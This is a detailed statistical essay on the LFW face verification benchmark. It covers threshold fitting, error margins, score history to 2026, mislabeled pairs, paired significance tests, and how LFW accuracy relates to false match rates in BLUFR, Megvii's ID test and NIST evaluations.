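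Fitting the threshold on the same fold that it scores, which takes only a small change to the code, would break the rules. So would choosing one threshold on all 6,000 pairs. Neither can lower the score. The threshold that does best on all ten folds gets at least as many pairs right overall as the one that does best on nine, and no more right on those nine, so it must do at least as well on the tenth. A threshold fitted to the tenth fold alone does at least as well on that fold as either of them.

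The gains can be significant when only a few mistakes remain. If refitting the threshold corrected the results for five pairs in the invented example, accuracy would rise from 99.80% to 99.88% with no change to the network. Published descriptions don't always show which procedure someone followed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that they computed an optimal threshold "in each fold" and then applied it, which could mean either procedure.

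**The error margin.** Sandberg's program departs from the rules in the number it prints after the "±". It prints the standard deviation of the ten accuracies without dividing by √10 to get the standard error, which would make the margin about 3.2 times too large. But it also calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squares by 10 instead of 9, which reduces the factor to exactly three. For the invented system, it would print 99.80 ± 0.18% instead of 99.80 ± 0.06%.

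*Validate on LFW*, Sandberg's guide to testing FaceNet models, gives a sample result of 0.99650 ± 0.00252 without defining the margin. If the margin comes from the same calculation, the official standard error is 0.00084, or 0.08 percentage points.

Published results appear to mix standard deviations and standard errors. In the survey by Learned-Miller and colleagues, a 2012 method scored 92.42 ± 1.08% and a 2013 method scored 92.52 ± 0.38%, both with labeled outside data. At this accuracy, chance alone should give scores on folds of 600 independent pairs a standard deviation of about 1.08 points, and so a standard error of about 0.34. The first margin therefore looks like a standard deviation and the second like a standard error. For 1.08 to be a standard error, the fold accuracies would need a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which is hard to believe. Treating both margins as the same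 measure would make the 2012 result seem much less certain than the 2013 one.

Some programs leave out the margin. Alibaba's *Source code for easycv.core.evaluation.faceid_pair_eval*, part of a computer vision toolkit, chooses thresholds as Sandberg's program does but reports only the mean accuracy. It also makes the highest accuracy the toolkit's default criterion for the best model, which makes it easy for developers to select models using the same pairs on which they later report accuracy.

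Sandberg's program computes one embedding from each photograph and another from its mirror image, then adds the two and rescales the sum to length one before comparing faces. This follows the rule about judging each pair alone, since the mirror image contains no new information, but the tested system differs from one that uses a single embedding per photograph.

Wu and colleagues found that the published results for ArcFace and four other methods used this sum, while those for a sixth, MagFace, used only the original photographs. They retrained all six methods and tested each both ways. On LFW, adding the mirror image raised accuracy for one method, lowered it for three and made no difference for two. CosFace changed the most, falling from 99.82% to 99.75%, or four more mistakes. The average over five test sets rose slightly for every method, so a developer might still reasonably use mirror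 images, even though they don't consistently help on LFW.

Wu and colleagues also found that developers differed in how they ordered the color channels and scaled the pixel values. Sandberg's guide has further options, including how much space to leave around the face and whether to subtract an average from the embeddings. Any of these choices can change which of the 6,000 pairs a system gets wrong, even though the pairs themselves stay the same.

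## Scores from 2007 to 2026 and how small a difference they can show

In 2007 the best method tested on LFW got more than a quarter of the 6,000 pairs wrong. By 2015 the best system got fewer than one in 400 wrong, and scores have risen only slightly since. Each pair accounts for 0.017 percentage points, so 99.80% accuracy means 12 mistakes and 99.83% means 10.

### From 60% to 99.8%

Learned-Miller and colleagues collected most of the results below. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2015) reported the Baidu result in *Targeting Ultimate Accuracy*, and Wu and colleagues list the published ArcFace result.

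| Year | System | Training category | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Eigenfaces (method from 1991) | image-restricted, no outside data | 60.02 | 2,399 |
| 2007 | Nowak and Jurie | image-restricted, no outside data | 72.45 | 1,653 |
| 2009 | Pinto and colleagues | image-restricted, no outside data | 79.35 | 1,239 |
| 2011 | face.com | unrestricted, labeled outside data | 91.30 | 522 |
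| 2014 | DeepFace | unrestricted, labeled outside data | 97.35 | 159 |
| 2014 | DeepID2+ | unrestricted, labeled outside data | 99.47 | 32 |
| 2015 | FaceNet | unrestricted, labeled outside data | 99.63 | 22 |
| 2015 | Baidu | unrestricted, labeled outside data | 99.77 | 14 |
| 2019 | ArcFace | unrestricted, labeled outside data | 99.82 | 11 |

Taigman and Wolf (2011), in *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition*, call Nowak and Jurie's 72% the first non-trivial result on LFW. That seems fair, since a program given only each person's sex could reach about 69%. Nowak and Jurie designed their method for objects in general. It finds corresponding patches in two pictures, describes how they differ, and learns from labeled pairs which differences matter.

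Over the next two years, methods that used only LFW's own photographs improved mainly by combining many simple descriptions of a face. Pinto and colleagues, for example, combined 48 variants of a filter loosely modeled on the brain's first stage of visual processing.

The first systems to pass 90% used labeled photographs from outside LFW. Taigman and Wolf built one of them at face.com, a company whose users had indexed almost 31 billion images of over 100 million people. Their system made a three-dimensional model of each face from a single photograph, turned the model to face the camera and corrected the lighting. They ran it on LFW without tuning it to the dataset. When they set the threshold high enough to reject every mismatched pair, it accepted over 55% of the matched ones, nearly twice the best earlier result.

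DeepFace and the systems below it in the table are deep neural networks trained on large labeled collections. Their scores don't simply follow the amount of training data, which was 290,000 photographs for DeepID2+, four million for DeepFace and 260 million for FaceNet.

More data did help when the network stayed the same. Liu and colleagues trained one network design on three collections:

| People | Photographs | Error rate on LFW (%) | Mistakes |
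|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150,000 | 3.10 | 186 |
| 9,000 | 450,000 | 1.35 | 81 |
| 18,000 | 1.2 million | 0.87 | 52 |

They then combined networks that each looked at a different patch of the face. Using seven patches cut the mistakes to 19, while using nine gave 21. They kept seven, apparently because of this two-mistake difference on the same pairs they used to report their final accuracy. Combining ten such models reduced the mistakes to 14.

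Scores in the other training categories rose too. By 2014, one method had reached 95.89% without any outside data, higher than any system's score three years earlier.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Specialized networks have stayed at about 99.8%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe LFW as saturated, meaning most recent systems score so close to 100% that the test no longer separates them well. Liu and colleagues had already asked for a new benchmark in 2015, when their system made only nine mistakes, not counting known labeling errors. Many researchers now try to improve accuracy on harder photographs. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), who work on surveillance images, write in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* that recent methods are around 25–50% less accurate at identifying people in collections of such images than on standard benchmarks.

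LFW still separates weaker systems clearly. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested 27 openly available language models that accept images. They gave each model the two photographs in a pair and asked, yes or no, whether they showed the same person. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 93.28%, or 403 mistakes, which is about the same as the best specialized systems in 2012. In the same study, a dedicated face recognition network scored 99.83%, and one trained only on computer-generated faces scored 98.27%.

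Thirteen of the 27 models scored below 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.48%, while the 32-billion version scored 79.32%. Extra training on faces seemed to help a little. FaceLLM-8B, made by training the general model InternVL3 further on faces, scored 90.65%, compared with 87.92% for the ordinary InternVL3 of the same size.

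A yes-or-no answer leaves no threshold to adjust, so a model that strongly favors one answer will score badly even if it can partly tell faces apart. The model LLaVA-v1.5-7b scored exactly 50.00% on LFW and five other test sets, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer.

For Qwen2-VL-7B, though, the form of the question probably wasn't the main problem, because its error rate was similar when it was asked for a similarity score. Öztürk and colleagues asked it for scores on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, a test set with separate pairs for four ethnic groups, and its equal error rate was 34.39%. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked it yes-or-no questions on the same test set and found an average accuracy of 67.75%, which is about 32% errors. Its 93% on LFW therefore largely reflects how easy the pairs are. The dedicated network averaged 98.40% on the harder set.

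Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because of restrictions in the datasets' licenses. Their results are also more than a year old, so they don't show how the strongest current models would perform.

Learning from faces without identity labels remains much harder. *Learning All-in-One Face Analysis Model from Unlabeled Video* (November 2026) reports 76.57% on LFW for a network that learned from unlabeled videos, the best of the six unsupervised methods it compares and close to the 76.18% that a system from 2008 scored.

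The same comparison lists ArcFace at 99.53%, although its usual published score is 99.82%, a difference of 17 pairs. ArcFace is a method for training networks, and networks of different sizes trained on different photographs can all be called ArcFace. A score is therefore hard to interpret when it is reported with only the method's name.

### What people score

Papers on LFW often compare their accuracy with a human score of 97.53%. It comes from the 2009 experiment with cropped photographs, which ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten people judged each pair and rated how confident they were, and the researchers averaged the ten answers. They repeated the test with different parts of the photographs hidden:

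| What people saw | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 99.20 | 48 |
| Face only | 97.53 | 148 |
| Surroundings only, face hidden | 94.27 | 344 |

All three scores come from groups of ten people, and a typical individual would probably do worse, because averaging removes many individual mistakes. If nine people were each right on 80% of pairs and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right on 98%. Real people tend to find the same pairs difficult, so the benefit is smaller in practice. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that one person looking at cropped faces gets 97.53% right.

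The date when computers overtook people also depends on which human score in the table is used. The title of a 2014 paper claimed that its method, GaussianFace, surpassed human-level performance on LFW. GaussianFace scored 98.52%, which is above the human score for faces alone but below the 99.20% for whole photographs. DeepID2+ passed both human scores later that year. The face-only score is arguably the fairer comparison for a system that crops tightly.

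Many of the faces were also familiar celebrities. People would probably do worse on strangers, who are what a border guard mostly sees.

A system that outscores people on LFW is not necessarily better than people at recognizing faces in general. The most direct evidence comes from Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015), who worked at the company behind Face++. Their network scored 99.50% on LFW, above even the 99.20% that people scored on whole photographs. When they tried it in a real security setting, it still performed clearly worse than people.

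Blanton, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Human and Automated Face Verification Accuracy*, compared people with two algorithms on IJB-A, a collection whose faces appear at any angle. They used 976 matched comparisons and about 10,000 mismatched ones. Each mismatched comparison paired two people of the same sex with fairly similar skin tones, which removed many of the easy cases in LFW. Ten people judged each comparison, and the researchers averaged their answers after excluding anyone who was right 60% of the time or less. At every false match rate, people accepted many more matched comparisons than either algorithm did.

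However, the better of the two algorithms was well behind the best of its time. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it accepted 93.56% of LFW's matched pairs, while Liu and colleagues' system accepted 99.41%. The study shows that people cope well with photographs unlike those in LFW, but not that they would have beaten the best system of 2016, let alone today's.

### How large a gap has to be

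Suppose a system would be right on 99.8% of an unlimited supply of pairs like those in LFW. On any particular 6,000 pairs, its score would vary by chance. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.998 \times 0.002}{6000}} \approx 0.00058$$

or about 0.06 percentage points, which is 3.5 pairs. A system that makes 12 mistakes could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 99.65% to 99.90%, the 95% confidence interval. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because many LFW pairs share people or photographs.

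The six methods that Wu and colleagues retrained under the same conditions all fall inside this range. With mirror images included, they scored from 99.75% to 99.83%:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 99.83 | 10 |
| MagFace | 99.82 | 11 |
| AdaFace | 99.82 | 11 |
| ArcFace | 99.80 | 12 |
| CurricularFace | 99.78 | 13 |
| CosFace | 99.75 | 15 |

Two systems that judged the same pairs are better compared directly than by two such margins. A pair that is hard for one system is often hard for the other, and a direct comparison cancels out this shared luck.

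**A paired test.** McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one of the two systems is right. Let *b* be the number that only the first system gets wrong, and *c* the number that only the second gets wrong. If the systems are equally good, each of these pairs is like a coin toss, equally likely to count against either one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed is

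$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

when *b* and *c* differ. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if *p* is below 5%.

CosFace made 15 mistakes and SphereFace 10. The published scores don't reveal how many of these they shared, but the result can be worked out for different possibilities:

| Mistakes in common | Only CosFace wrong | Only SphereFace wrong | *p* |
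|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 23% |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 42% |

Even in the first row, where SphereFace is right on every pair that CosFace gets right, the difference isn't significant. So a gap of five pairs on LFW is never significant at the 5% level under this test. The smallest gap that can be significant is six pairs, or 0.10 percentage points, and only if all the disagreements go the same way. If two systems disagree on 20 pairs, one of them has to be right on at least 15, which is a gap of ten pairs, or 0.17 points.

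The comparison between CosFace and SphereFace is weaker still because they are the best and worst of six methods. Six methods allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and the largest difference among them will often look impressive by chance.

Larger gaps can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues' system made 14 mistakes and FaceNet made 22, which they report as about 38% less error. If FaceNet also made all 14 of those mistakes, the systems differ on 8 pairs, all missed by FaceNet, and *p* is below 1%. If the only pairs both systems missed were the five known at the time to be mislabeled, they differ on 26 pairs, 17 missed by FaceNet and 9 by Liu and colleagues' system, and *p* is 17%.

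Anyone could settle such questions with a paired test if developers published their results pair by pair, but the test can't be done from accuracies alone. Taigman and Wolf released all 6,000 of their similarity scores in 2011, and Liu and colleagues printed the 14 pairs that their system got wrong.

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, so a significant difference between them wouldn't prove that one training method is better than the other. Retraining with the same method on slightly different data can change the score as much as switching methods does.

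Wu and colleagues trained all six methods on several versions of one collection. Two versions differed only in one cleaning step, which merged separate folders of the same person's photographs. ArcFace made 10 mistakes on LFW after training on the version without this step and 17 after training on the cleaner one, going from joint best of the six methods to worst. AdaFace went from worst, with 13 mistakes, to best, with 10.

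Cleaner data is unlikely to have made ArcFace worse, since ArcFace's average over LFW and two harder test sets of the same people rose slightly, as did every other method's. Most of the changes in ranking on LFW are probably noise.

### Seven wrong labels

Some of the mistakes that remain are in the answer key. The Labeled Faces in the Wild website gives these details of the seven mislabeled matched pairs:

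| Fold | Name on the pair | Photographs | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Janica Kostelic | 1 and 2 | Photograph 1 shows Anja Paerson |
| 1 | Nora Bendijo | 1 and 2 | Photograph 2 shows Flor Montulo |
| 1 | Martha Bowen | 1 and 2 | Photograph 2 shows Gabrielle Rose |
| 5 | Jim O'Brien | 1 and 2 | Two people have this name |
| 5 | Jim O'Brien | 1 and 3 | Two people have this name |
| 5 | Elisabeth Schumacher | 1 and 2 | Photograph 1 shows Elizabeth Schumacher, a different person |
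| 7 | Debra Messing | 1 and 2 | Photograph 2 shows Ruve Robertson |

The text above the curators' list gives the number of errors as six. The curators added the pair in fold 7 in January 2018 and probably didn't update the text. Only five of the errors were known in 2015, so others may still be undiscovered.

Face recognition systems have helped find errors in the dataset. Taigman and Wolf's system clearly separated the two Jim O'Briens, both basketball coaches, which exposed an error that nobody had reported in almost four years.

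Wrong names affect mismatched pairs much less. If one photograph has the wrong name, the other usually still shows someone else, so "different" is still the right answer. The curators found no mismatched pair in which a naming error had put two photographs of the same person together.

**The score of a flawless system.** A system that judged every face correctly would reject all seven pairs and lose a point for each. It would get 5,993 of the 6,000 pairs right:

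$$\frac{5993}{6000} \approx 99.88\%$$

A system that never makes a mistake would score 99.50% on folds 1 and 5, 99.83% on fold 7 and 100% on the other seven. The standard error calculated from these ten accuracies is 0.07 percentage points, so its developers would report 99.88 ± 0.07%. This margin comes entirely from the uneven spread of wrong labels across the folds.

In their survey, Learned-Miller and colleagues put the ceiling at 5,995 pairs, or about 99.9%, based on the five labeling errors known then. Those errors accounted for five of FaceNet's 22 mistakes, which they also examined. One of the other 17 was a matched pair of photographs of Nicole Kidman, who wears an artificial nose in one of them to play Virginia Woolf in *The Hours*. The researchers doubt that anyone should keep training a system until it gets that pair right.

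At today's accuracy, wrong labels can outnumber real mistakes. A system that scores 99.80% and rejects all seven mislabeled pairs has made five real mistakes. If the six methods that Wu and colleagues retrained also rejected all seven, each made between three and eight real mistakes.

The curators left the errors in to keep new results comparable with earlier ones and to avoid confusion, and because there were few to correct. They also wrote that they didn't expect the errors to affect accuracy significantly.

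That was true in the early years, when seven pairs were a tiny part of 1,653 mistakes. It's less true now, because if some developers corrected the labels and others didn't, the corrected scores could rise by up to 0.12 percentage points, more than the whole spread among the six retrained methods. Leaving the errors in place also limits how high an accurate system can score, and the best systems have nearly reached that limit.

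### Company claims near the ceiling

Companies have reported LFW scores since the early years, often with little explanation. Learned-Miller and colleagues put several of these systems in a short separate section because the public details were too brief to review. Those systems scored from 92.90% (VisionLabs, 2013) to 99.00% (Uni-Ubi, 2015). Tencent gave more detail about its 2015 system, which scored 99.65%. It said that none of the roughly 20,000 people in its training data were in LFW.

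A company that advertises 99.87% is reporting eight mistakes, one more than a flawless system would be marked down for, because seven pairs are mislabeled. If the eight include all seven of those pairs, the system made only one real mistake. But it could also have got the same score by accepting some of the mislabeled pairs, which the scoring counts as correct, and making several real mistakes elsewhere.

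The claim also doesn't show that the product is better than a competitor's product that scores 99.80%. The gap is four pairs, which is too small to be significant on the paired test, no matter which pairs each product gets wrong.

A system can score above 99.88%, but that doesn't mean it recognizes faces better. A system that scores 99.90% has made six mistakes, so it must have declared at least one of the seven mislabeled pairs to be the same person. This could happen by luck, for instance if the two people look alike. But Learned-Miller and colleagues think that a system that is almost perfect elsewhere and also agrees with the wrong labels has probably been fitted to the test data in some way.

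## What the score says about false matches at strict thresholds

A system that scores 99.80% on LFW makes 12 mistakes. If they split evenly, six of the 3,000 mismatched pairs are false matches, a false match rate (FMR) of 0.2%. A lock with that rate would open for one stranger in 500. NIST reports its one-to-one results for visa and border photographs at an FMR of one in a million, which is 2,000 times stricter.

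Mistakes need not split evenly between false matches and false non-matches, but in one published breakdown they nearly do. *DeepVisage* (Hasnat, Bohné and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that made 23 mistakes on LFW, with 1.56 false non-matches for every false match, which works out at 14 false non-matches and nine false matches. Three of the 14 were mislabeled pairs that the network had judged correctly, leaving 11 real false non-matches. Wrong labels matter more at 99.80% accuracy, where there are only 12 mistakes. If wrong labels account for seven of them, at most five are real false matches, so the FMR on the test is at most one in 600.

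Developers normally choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on LFW's training folds. A face-recognition lock needs a much higher threshold, so it will reject more authorized users, but LFW accuracy doesn't show how many more. It also covers only strangers who present their own unaltered faces, not attackers, who have to raise the similarity score further to pass a stricter threshold.

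### When impostors are rare

Suppose an airport gate compares each traveler's face with their passport photograph, and one traveler in 10,000 is using somebody else's passport. The gate's FMR and false non-match rate (FNMR) are both 0.2%, so it would score 99.8% on LFW. A million travelers would produce these results on average:

| Traveler | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using their own passport | 997,900 | 2,000 | 999,900 |
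| Using someone else's | 0.2 | 99.8 | 100 |

The gate is still right 99.8% of the time, but only one in 21 of the about 2,100 people it stops is an impostor. On LFW, where half the pairs are mismatched, 99.8% of the same system's rejections would be correct. An officer who knew only the LFW score might expect nearly everyone the gate stops to be an impostor.

Two systems with the same LFW score can also perform very differently at this gate. A system whose LFW mistakes are all false matches has an FMR of 0.4% and an FNMR of zero, so it would let through 0.4 impostors per million travelers and wrongly stop nobody. If the mistakes are all false non-matches, the system would catch every impostor but wrongly stop about 4,000 people. Which system is better depends on how much harm one impostor can do.

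### When a system searches a gallery

In a search, nearly every comparison is between two different people. Suppose the police compare a photograph with a gallery of 5,000 people that includes the person they want. If the system's FMR and FNMR are both 0.2%, the search almost always returns the right person, along with about ten wrong ones. If the person isn't in the gallery, every match is wrong. On LFW, 99.8% of the pairs that the same system accepts are real matches.

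For someone who isn't in a gallery of *G* people, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^G$$

if the comparisons are independent. At an FMR of 0.2%, this chance passes 50% with about 350 people in the gallery. The average number of false matches per search is simply *G* times the FMR:

| People in the gallery | FMR of 0.2% | FMR of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.7 | 0.00035 |
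| 5,000 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 12 million | 24,000 | 12 |

The last row is the gallery size that Grother describes.

Some systems return only the most similar faces, however many pass the threshold. A large gallery still makes them less accurate, because it is more likely to contain a stranger who looks more like the photograph than the right person does. In *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015), Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues hid one photograph of a known person among photographs of strangers and checked whether a system ranked it first. Systems that succeeded more than 95% of the time with ten strangers, which the researchers consider equivalent to the scale of LFW, succeeded 35–75% of the time with a million. Current systems would do better, but a larger gallery makes the task harder for any system.

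Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that new participants must now meet a minimum standard on one-to-one comparisons before taking NIST's search test.

### What 3,000 mismatched pairs can resolve

A developer could raise the threshold and measure the FMR on LFW again, but the test has too few mismatched pairs to measure a very low rate. The smallest FMR above zero that it can produce is one in 3,000, and a single false match is weak evidence. Dai and colleagues express the lowest FMR that a test can resolve as

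$$\text{FMR}_{\min} = \frac{k}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of independent mismatched comparisons and *k* is the number of false matches that a tester wants to see before trusting the estimate. The rule of 30, which comes from speaker recognition tests, sets *k* at 30. With 3,000 pairs, that gives a lowest FMR of 1%. Computer vision researchers often use a looser rule of ten, which gives 0.33%.

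Dai and colleagues put the uncertainty at about ±62% even with ten errors, and the same calculation gives about ±36% for 30 errors. The six false matches in the opening example are too few to meet either rule. With six in 3,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true FMR runs from about one in 1,400 to one in 230.

Stricter targets need many more pairs:

| Target FMR | Expected false matches in 3,000 pairs | Pairs needed, rule of ten | Pairs needed, rule of 30 |
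|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.03 | 1 million | 3 million |
| One in a million | 0.003 | 10 million | 30 million |

**No false matches at all.** A system may accept none of the 3,000 mismatched pairs, but that doesn't make its FMR zero. If its true FMR is *p*, the chance of a clean record on independent pairs is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

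At *p* = 0.1%, the chance of a clean record is 5%. A clean record therefore rules out only rates above about 0.1%, or one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A system that accepts one stranger in 10,000, 100 times NIST's rate for border photographs, would have a 74% chance of a clean record.

The shortage of pairs also affects the threshold. A tester sets the threshold for a target FMR by sorting the scores of the mismatched pairs and letting only the highest few pass. A target of 0.1% lets three of LFW's 3,000 mismatched pairs pass. Any target below one in 3,000 lets none pass, so the threshold goes just above the highest score. Targets of one in 10,000 and one in a million therefore give the same threshold and the same true accept rate (TAR). A paper could report a TAR "at an FMR of one in a million" from the standard pairs, but that TAR would depend on the score of a single mismatched pair.

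### Pairs that share people

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a person aren't fully independent. If a network places one man's embedding unusually close to those of many other people, that placement may cause several false matches. Ten false matches that all involve him are much weaker evidence of how often the network confuses strangers in general than ten that involve 20 different people.

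Dai and colleagues measure the loss by asking how many independent comparisons would give an equally precise estimate:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{FMR}})}$$

Here *p* is the true FMR, and the denominator is the variance of the estimated FMR, which measures how much the estimate would change if the tester drew new people. When the pairs are independent, *N*eff equals the number of pairs. If pairs that share a person tend to fail together, the variance grows and *N*eff shrinks. For example, if sharing raised the variance on LFW by 50%, the 3,000 mismatched pairs would count as only 2,000 independent pairs, and the lowest FMR under the rule of ten would rise from 0.33% to 0.5%.

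The actual loss on the standard test is probably smaller. Its 3,000 mismatched pairs have 6,000 positions to fill from 5,749 people, so a typical pair shares a person with only about two other pairs.

Overlap between pairs becomes a serious problem when testers make more pairs from the same photographs. One hundred people can form 4,950 pairs, but each person is in 99 of them. The 5,749 people in LFW can form about 16.5 million pairs, which Dai and colleagues treat as the upper limit on independent comparisons, however many photographs each person has. They also cite a lower limit of half the number of people, or about 2,900 for LFW. Under the rule of ten, testers could measure an FMR as low as about one in 1.7 million at the upper limit, but only 0.35% at the lower limit. The actual number of independent comparisons lies between these limits and depends on the system and the threshold. For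 the larger IJB-C set, Dai and colleagues estimate that 15.6 million mismatched comparisons are equivalent to about 2.7 million independent ones at an FMR of one in a million.

### BLUFR: the same photographs with a stricter threshold

In 2014 Shengcai Liao and colleagues published BLUFR (Benchmark of Large-scale Unconstrained Face Recognition), which uses LFW's photographs to test systems at lower false match rates. In each of its ten trials, the system compares every test photograph with every other, producing about 157,000 matched and 47 million mismatched scores on average. Those totals imply about 9,700 test photographs per trial, which leaves roughly 3,500 of LFW's 13,233, presumably for training. At an FMR of 0.1%, a trial has about 47,000 false matches, compared with three on the standard pairs.

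The best method in the original BLUFR study accepted only 41.66% of matched pairs at that FMR. It described each face with a very long list of texture measurements and compared the lists using a statistical model called joint Bayesian. A method of the same kind had scored 95.17% on the standard test in 2013.

Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, soon raised the BLUFR result to 80.26% with a deep network. Hasnat and colleagues reached 98.65% three years later, and they also give results for two other networks, FSS and Center Loss:

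| System | Standard LFW accuracy (%) | Matched pairs accepted on BLUFR at an FMR of 0.1% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Texture measurements with joint Bayesian | 95.17 | 41.66 |
| Yi and colleagues | 97.73 | 80.26 |
| FSS | 98.20 | 89.8 |
| Center Loss | 99.28 | 92.97 |
| Hasnat and colleagues | 99.62 | 98.65 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps are far larger in the second. Yi and colleagues' network is less than two percentage points behind Hasnat and colleagues' on the standard test, but on BLUFR it rejects almost 20% of the matched pairs, compared with 1.35% for Hasnat and colleagues' network.

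The stricter threshold may not explain all of the first method's drop. Its 95.17% relied on about 100,000 labeled photographs from outside LFW, and the version in the BLUFR study may have had less training data. The first two BLUFR figures are also slightly pessimistic, because each is the average over the ten trials minus one standard deviation.

No single person dominates the original pairs, but BLUFR loses this advantage because it uses every possible pair. George W. Bush supplies more than half of the matched comparisons in any trial that includes all his photographs.

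Some papers don't make clear which list of pairs their figures come from. Hasnat and colleagues left Baidu's results out of their BLUFR comparison for this reason. Their own paper gives a TAR of 99.7% at an FMR of 0.1% on the standard 6,000 pairs, which can't be right. Those two rates would mean an accuracy of 99.8%, well above the 99.62% the network scored with a threshold chosen to maximize accuracy. A table in the same paper lists the 99.7% at an FMR of 1%, which is much more plausible.

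BLUFR also includes a search test. The system must rank the right person first, with a score above a threshold at which 1% of searches for people outside the gallery give a false alarm. Yi and colleagues' network, which scored 97.73% on the standard pairs, did this in 28.90% of searches. They concluded that face recognition was still far from meeting the needs of surveillance.

### Megvii's identity check

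The clearest early warning came from Megvii, the company behind Face++, whose network scored 99.50% on LFW, making 30 mistakes. In *Naive-Deep Face Recognition*, Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015) describe collecting five million web photographs of about 20,000 celebrities to train it and removing by hand everyone who appears in LFW. The final system used the 10,000 people with the most photographs and combined networks trained on four regions of the face.

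Zhou and colleagues then built a second test, the Chinese ID benchmark, to imitate a real security check. They collected its photographs offline, all of Chinese people. Many of its matched pairs show the same person at different ages. They set the threshold for a false match rate of one in 100,000, because security customers care most about how many of the right people a system accepts when it almost never accepts a wrong one.

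At that threshold the system accepted 66% of matched pairs and rejected the other 34%. Zhou and colleagues wrote that this result didn't meet their application's requirements. On LFW the system had made 30 mistakes, so even if all of them were false non-matches, it had rejected only 1% of matched pairs.

The researchers also showed people the pairs that the system had got wrong. When they averaged ten people's answers for each pair, the result was right for 90% of the pairs. So most of these pairs weren't impossible to judge, but this isn't a fair comparison between people and the system. People saw only the system's failures, and they might have failed on other pairs that it got right.

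The drop from LFW has at least two causes, a much stricter threshold and a different kind of photograph, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Zhou and colleagues point out that celebrities on the web tend to be young, smiling and wearing makeup, and that their training photographs included little variation in age. A result at a looser threshold on the same photographs would have helped show how much each cause contributed. They also don't give the size of the benchmark, which matters because, under the rule of ten, measuring an FMR of one in 100,000 needs a million independent mismatched comparisons.

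### NIST's one-to-one results

Face recognition has improved a lot since 2015, and NIST's results show how well the best systems now do at strict thresholds. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on government photographs that the developers can't see. The evaluation is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), but older papers call it the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT).

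Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarizes the results as of October 19, 2026. Neurotechnology is one of the competitors, but it lists others with better results in all six tests. The medians cover one algorithm per developer.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR (%) | Median FNMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | one in 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | one in 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
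| Visa and border | one in a million | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Visa and border, head angles at least 45 degrees apart | one in a million | 0.24 | 3.85 |
| Border | one in a million | 0.28 | 4.70 |
| Border and self-service kiosk | one in 100,000 | 3.34 | 13.17 |

The best system for comparing visa and border photographs rejects about one matched pair in 700 while accepting one mismatched pair in a million. A system that scores 99.80% on LFW, with its errors split evenly, rejects one matched pair in 500 and accepts one mismatched pair in 500, which is an FMR 2,000 times as high. This comparison shows how little of the current range of performance LFW covers, though it doesn't measure the gap between the two systems because the tests use different photographs.

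NIST's strict rates are also harder to achieve than they look, because these tests leave out pairs that show a man and a woman. About 38% of LFW's mismatched pairs should be of this kind. If a system never accepts such a pair and has an FMR of 0.2% on LFW, it accepts about one in 310 mismatched pairs of the same sex.

The number of people makes such rates measurable. NIST's border collection has more than a million people, who can form about 500 billion pairs.

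Systems that would be hard to tell apart on LFW may differ greatly here. On border photographs, the median FNMR is about 17 times the best. In March 2026, an algorithm in 112th place on this test rejected 1.08% of matched pairs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The leaders are much closer together, and Singal (2026) notes in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that their results on the more mature tests are converging, while competition is moving toward difficult photographs and differences between groups of people.

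Photograph quality still affects the accuracy of even the best software. At the kiosks, nobody supervises the camera, many people look down, and some faces are partly outside the picture. The best system rejects one in 30 matched pairs there, even though the permitted false match rate (FMR) is ten times higher than for border photographs.

An overall FMR can also hide large differences between groups. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on 18 million photographs of eight million people and found that the accuracy of most varied widely between demographic groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities remain. A threshold that accepts one stranger in a million overall may therefore accept many more when both people belong to a particular group.

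### What LFW was for

The curators can fairly say they meant LFW for comparing methods, not certifying products. Huang and colleagues themselves write that it isn't large enough to show that any software has been thoroughly tested.

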